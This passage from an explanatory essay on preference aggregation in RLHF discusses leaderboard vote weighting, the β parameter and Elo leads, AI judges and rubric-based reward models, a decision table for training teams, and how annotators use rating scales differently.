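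A leaderboard can undo this effect by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears, so the warning about Arena applies only to the extent that its ranking leaves such imbalances uncorrected. Weighting by pair does not correct for near-copies. If a leaderboard had eight near-copies of red, one blue and one green, green would come first, just as it did earlier when red was shown 80% of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction for reward models that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, so the eight copies would count for about as much as one model. This correction requires a measure of how similar two answers are.

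The size of β also determines how large a lead must be to establish which of two models has the higher average utility. On the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, the lead must be at least 85 points (a 62% win rate) if β = ln 99, but about 3 points are enough if β = 1.

### AI judges and rubrics

Developers can also replace human annotators with AI judges. In *TaP*, language models agreed with people around 80% of the time, and up to 90% in some cases, and agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. A single AI judge gives a reward model one fairly consistent set of preferences to fit, but the training data then contain no record of how users disagree.

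AI judges can also be wrong about what people want. In the memory study, a language model that saw the participants' stored memories predicted their strong preferences only 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. The judges also favoured answers that used memory much more often than the participants did. Participants' inconsistency can explain only part of the low accuracy. If people repeat a strong preference 73.9% of the time, and their choices are independent, a judge who knew each participant's probability of choosing each answer would predict between 73.9% and 84.6% of their choices.

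The study's own reward model reached 72.8%. It scores answers on a rubric of about a dozen features, such as the relevance of the memories used, and learns each feature's weight from human comparisons. Such rubrics make a reward model easier to interpret, but the weights are the same for everyone, so they describe one representative user, as the reward model in standard RLHF does.

Constitutional AI, where a model judges answers by a list of written principles, raises a similar issue. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone must still combine different people's views into the list and settle conflicts between its principles. None of these studies shows how much developers of the leading models still use human comparisons alongside AI judges, rubrics and tasks with answers that a computer can check.

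### What a training team could do

A team could start with a pilot study in which several people judge the same pairs and some of them judge those pairs again a few days later, with the order of the answers reversed. It should record who made each choice and keep all the votes rather than only the majority's. The results would point to different measures:

| What the team finds | What it could do |
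|---|---|
| People agree with strangers as often as with themselves | Keep standard RLHF |
| People differ, but β is close to 1 | Keep standard RLHF, draw the two answers independently, and collect more comparisons |
| People differ, β is large, and the team can collect new data | Sample both answers from the reference model and clip the rewards, or use Nash learning |
| People differ, β is large, and the team must reuse old data | Use Nash learning |
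| The remaining worst-case loss is still too large | Ask people again, or ask how strongly they prefer an answer |

The last row can apply even after a team adopts Nash learning. Repeating the same comparisons suits a team whose annotators return regularly and don't simply repeat their earlier choices. Otherwise, asking annotators how strongly they prefer one response is more practical, but the results depend on how people use the scale.

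*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) shows how differently annotators can use the same rating scale. When they scored the aesthetic quality of individual items from 1 to 5, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Annotators also agreed more closely on rankings when they compared pairs than when they rated items individually. If each person rates both answers, subtracting one score from the other removes a tendency to rate everything high or low, but not a tendency to use extreme scores. Someone who scores two answers 5 and 1 counts twice as much as someone who scores them 4 and 2, even if both care equally.

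A simpler option is to ask whether the chosen answer is slightly or much better, as the memory study did. Its participants repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, which we would expect if the labels reflect real gaps in utility, though the sample is too small to be sure. In the tie example, suppose the minority always say "much better" and the majority always say "slightly better". If the developer gives strong preferences even a little more weight than slight ones, *a* correctly comes out ahead.
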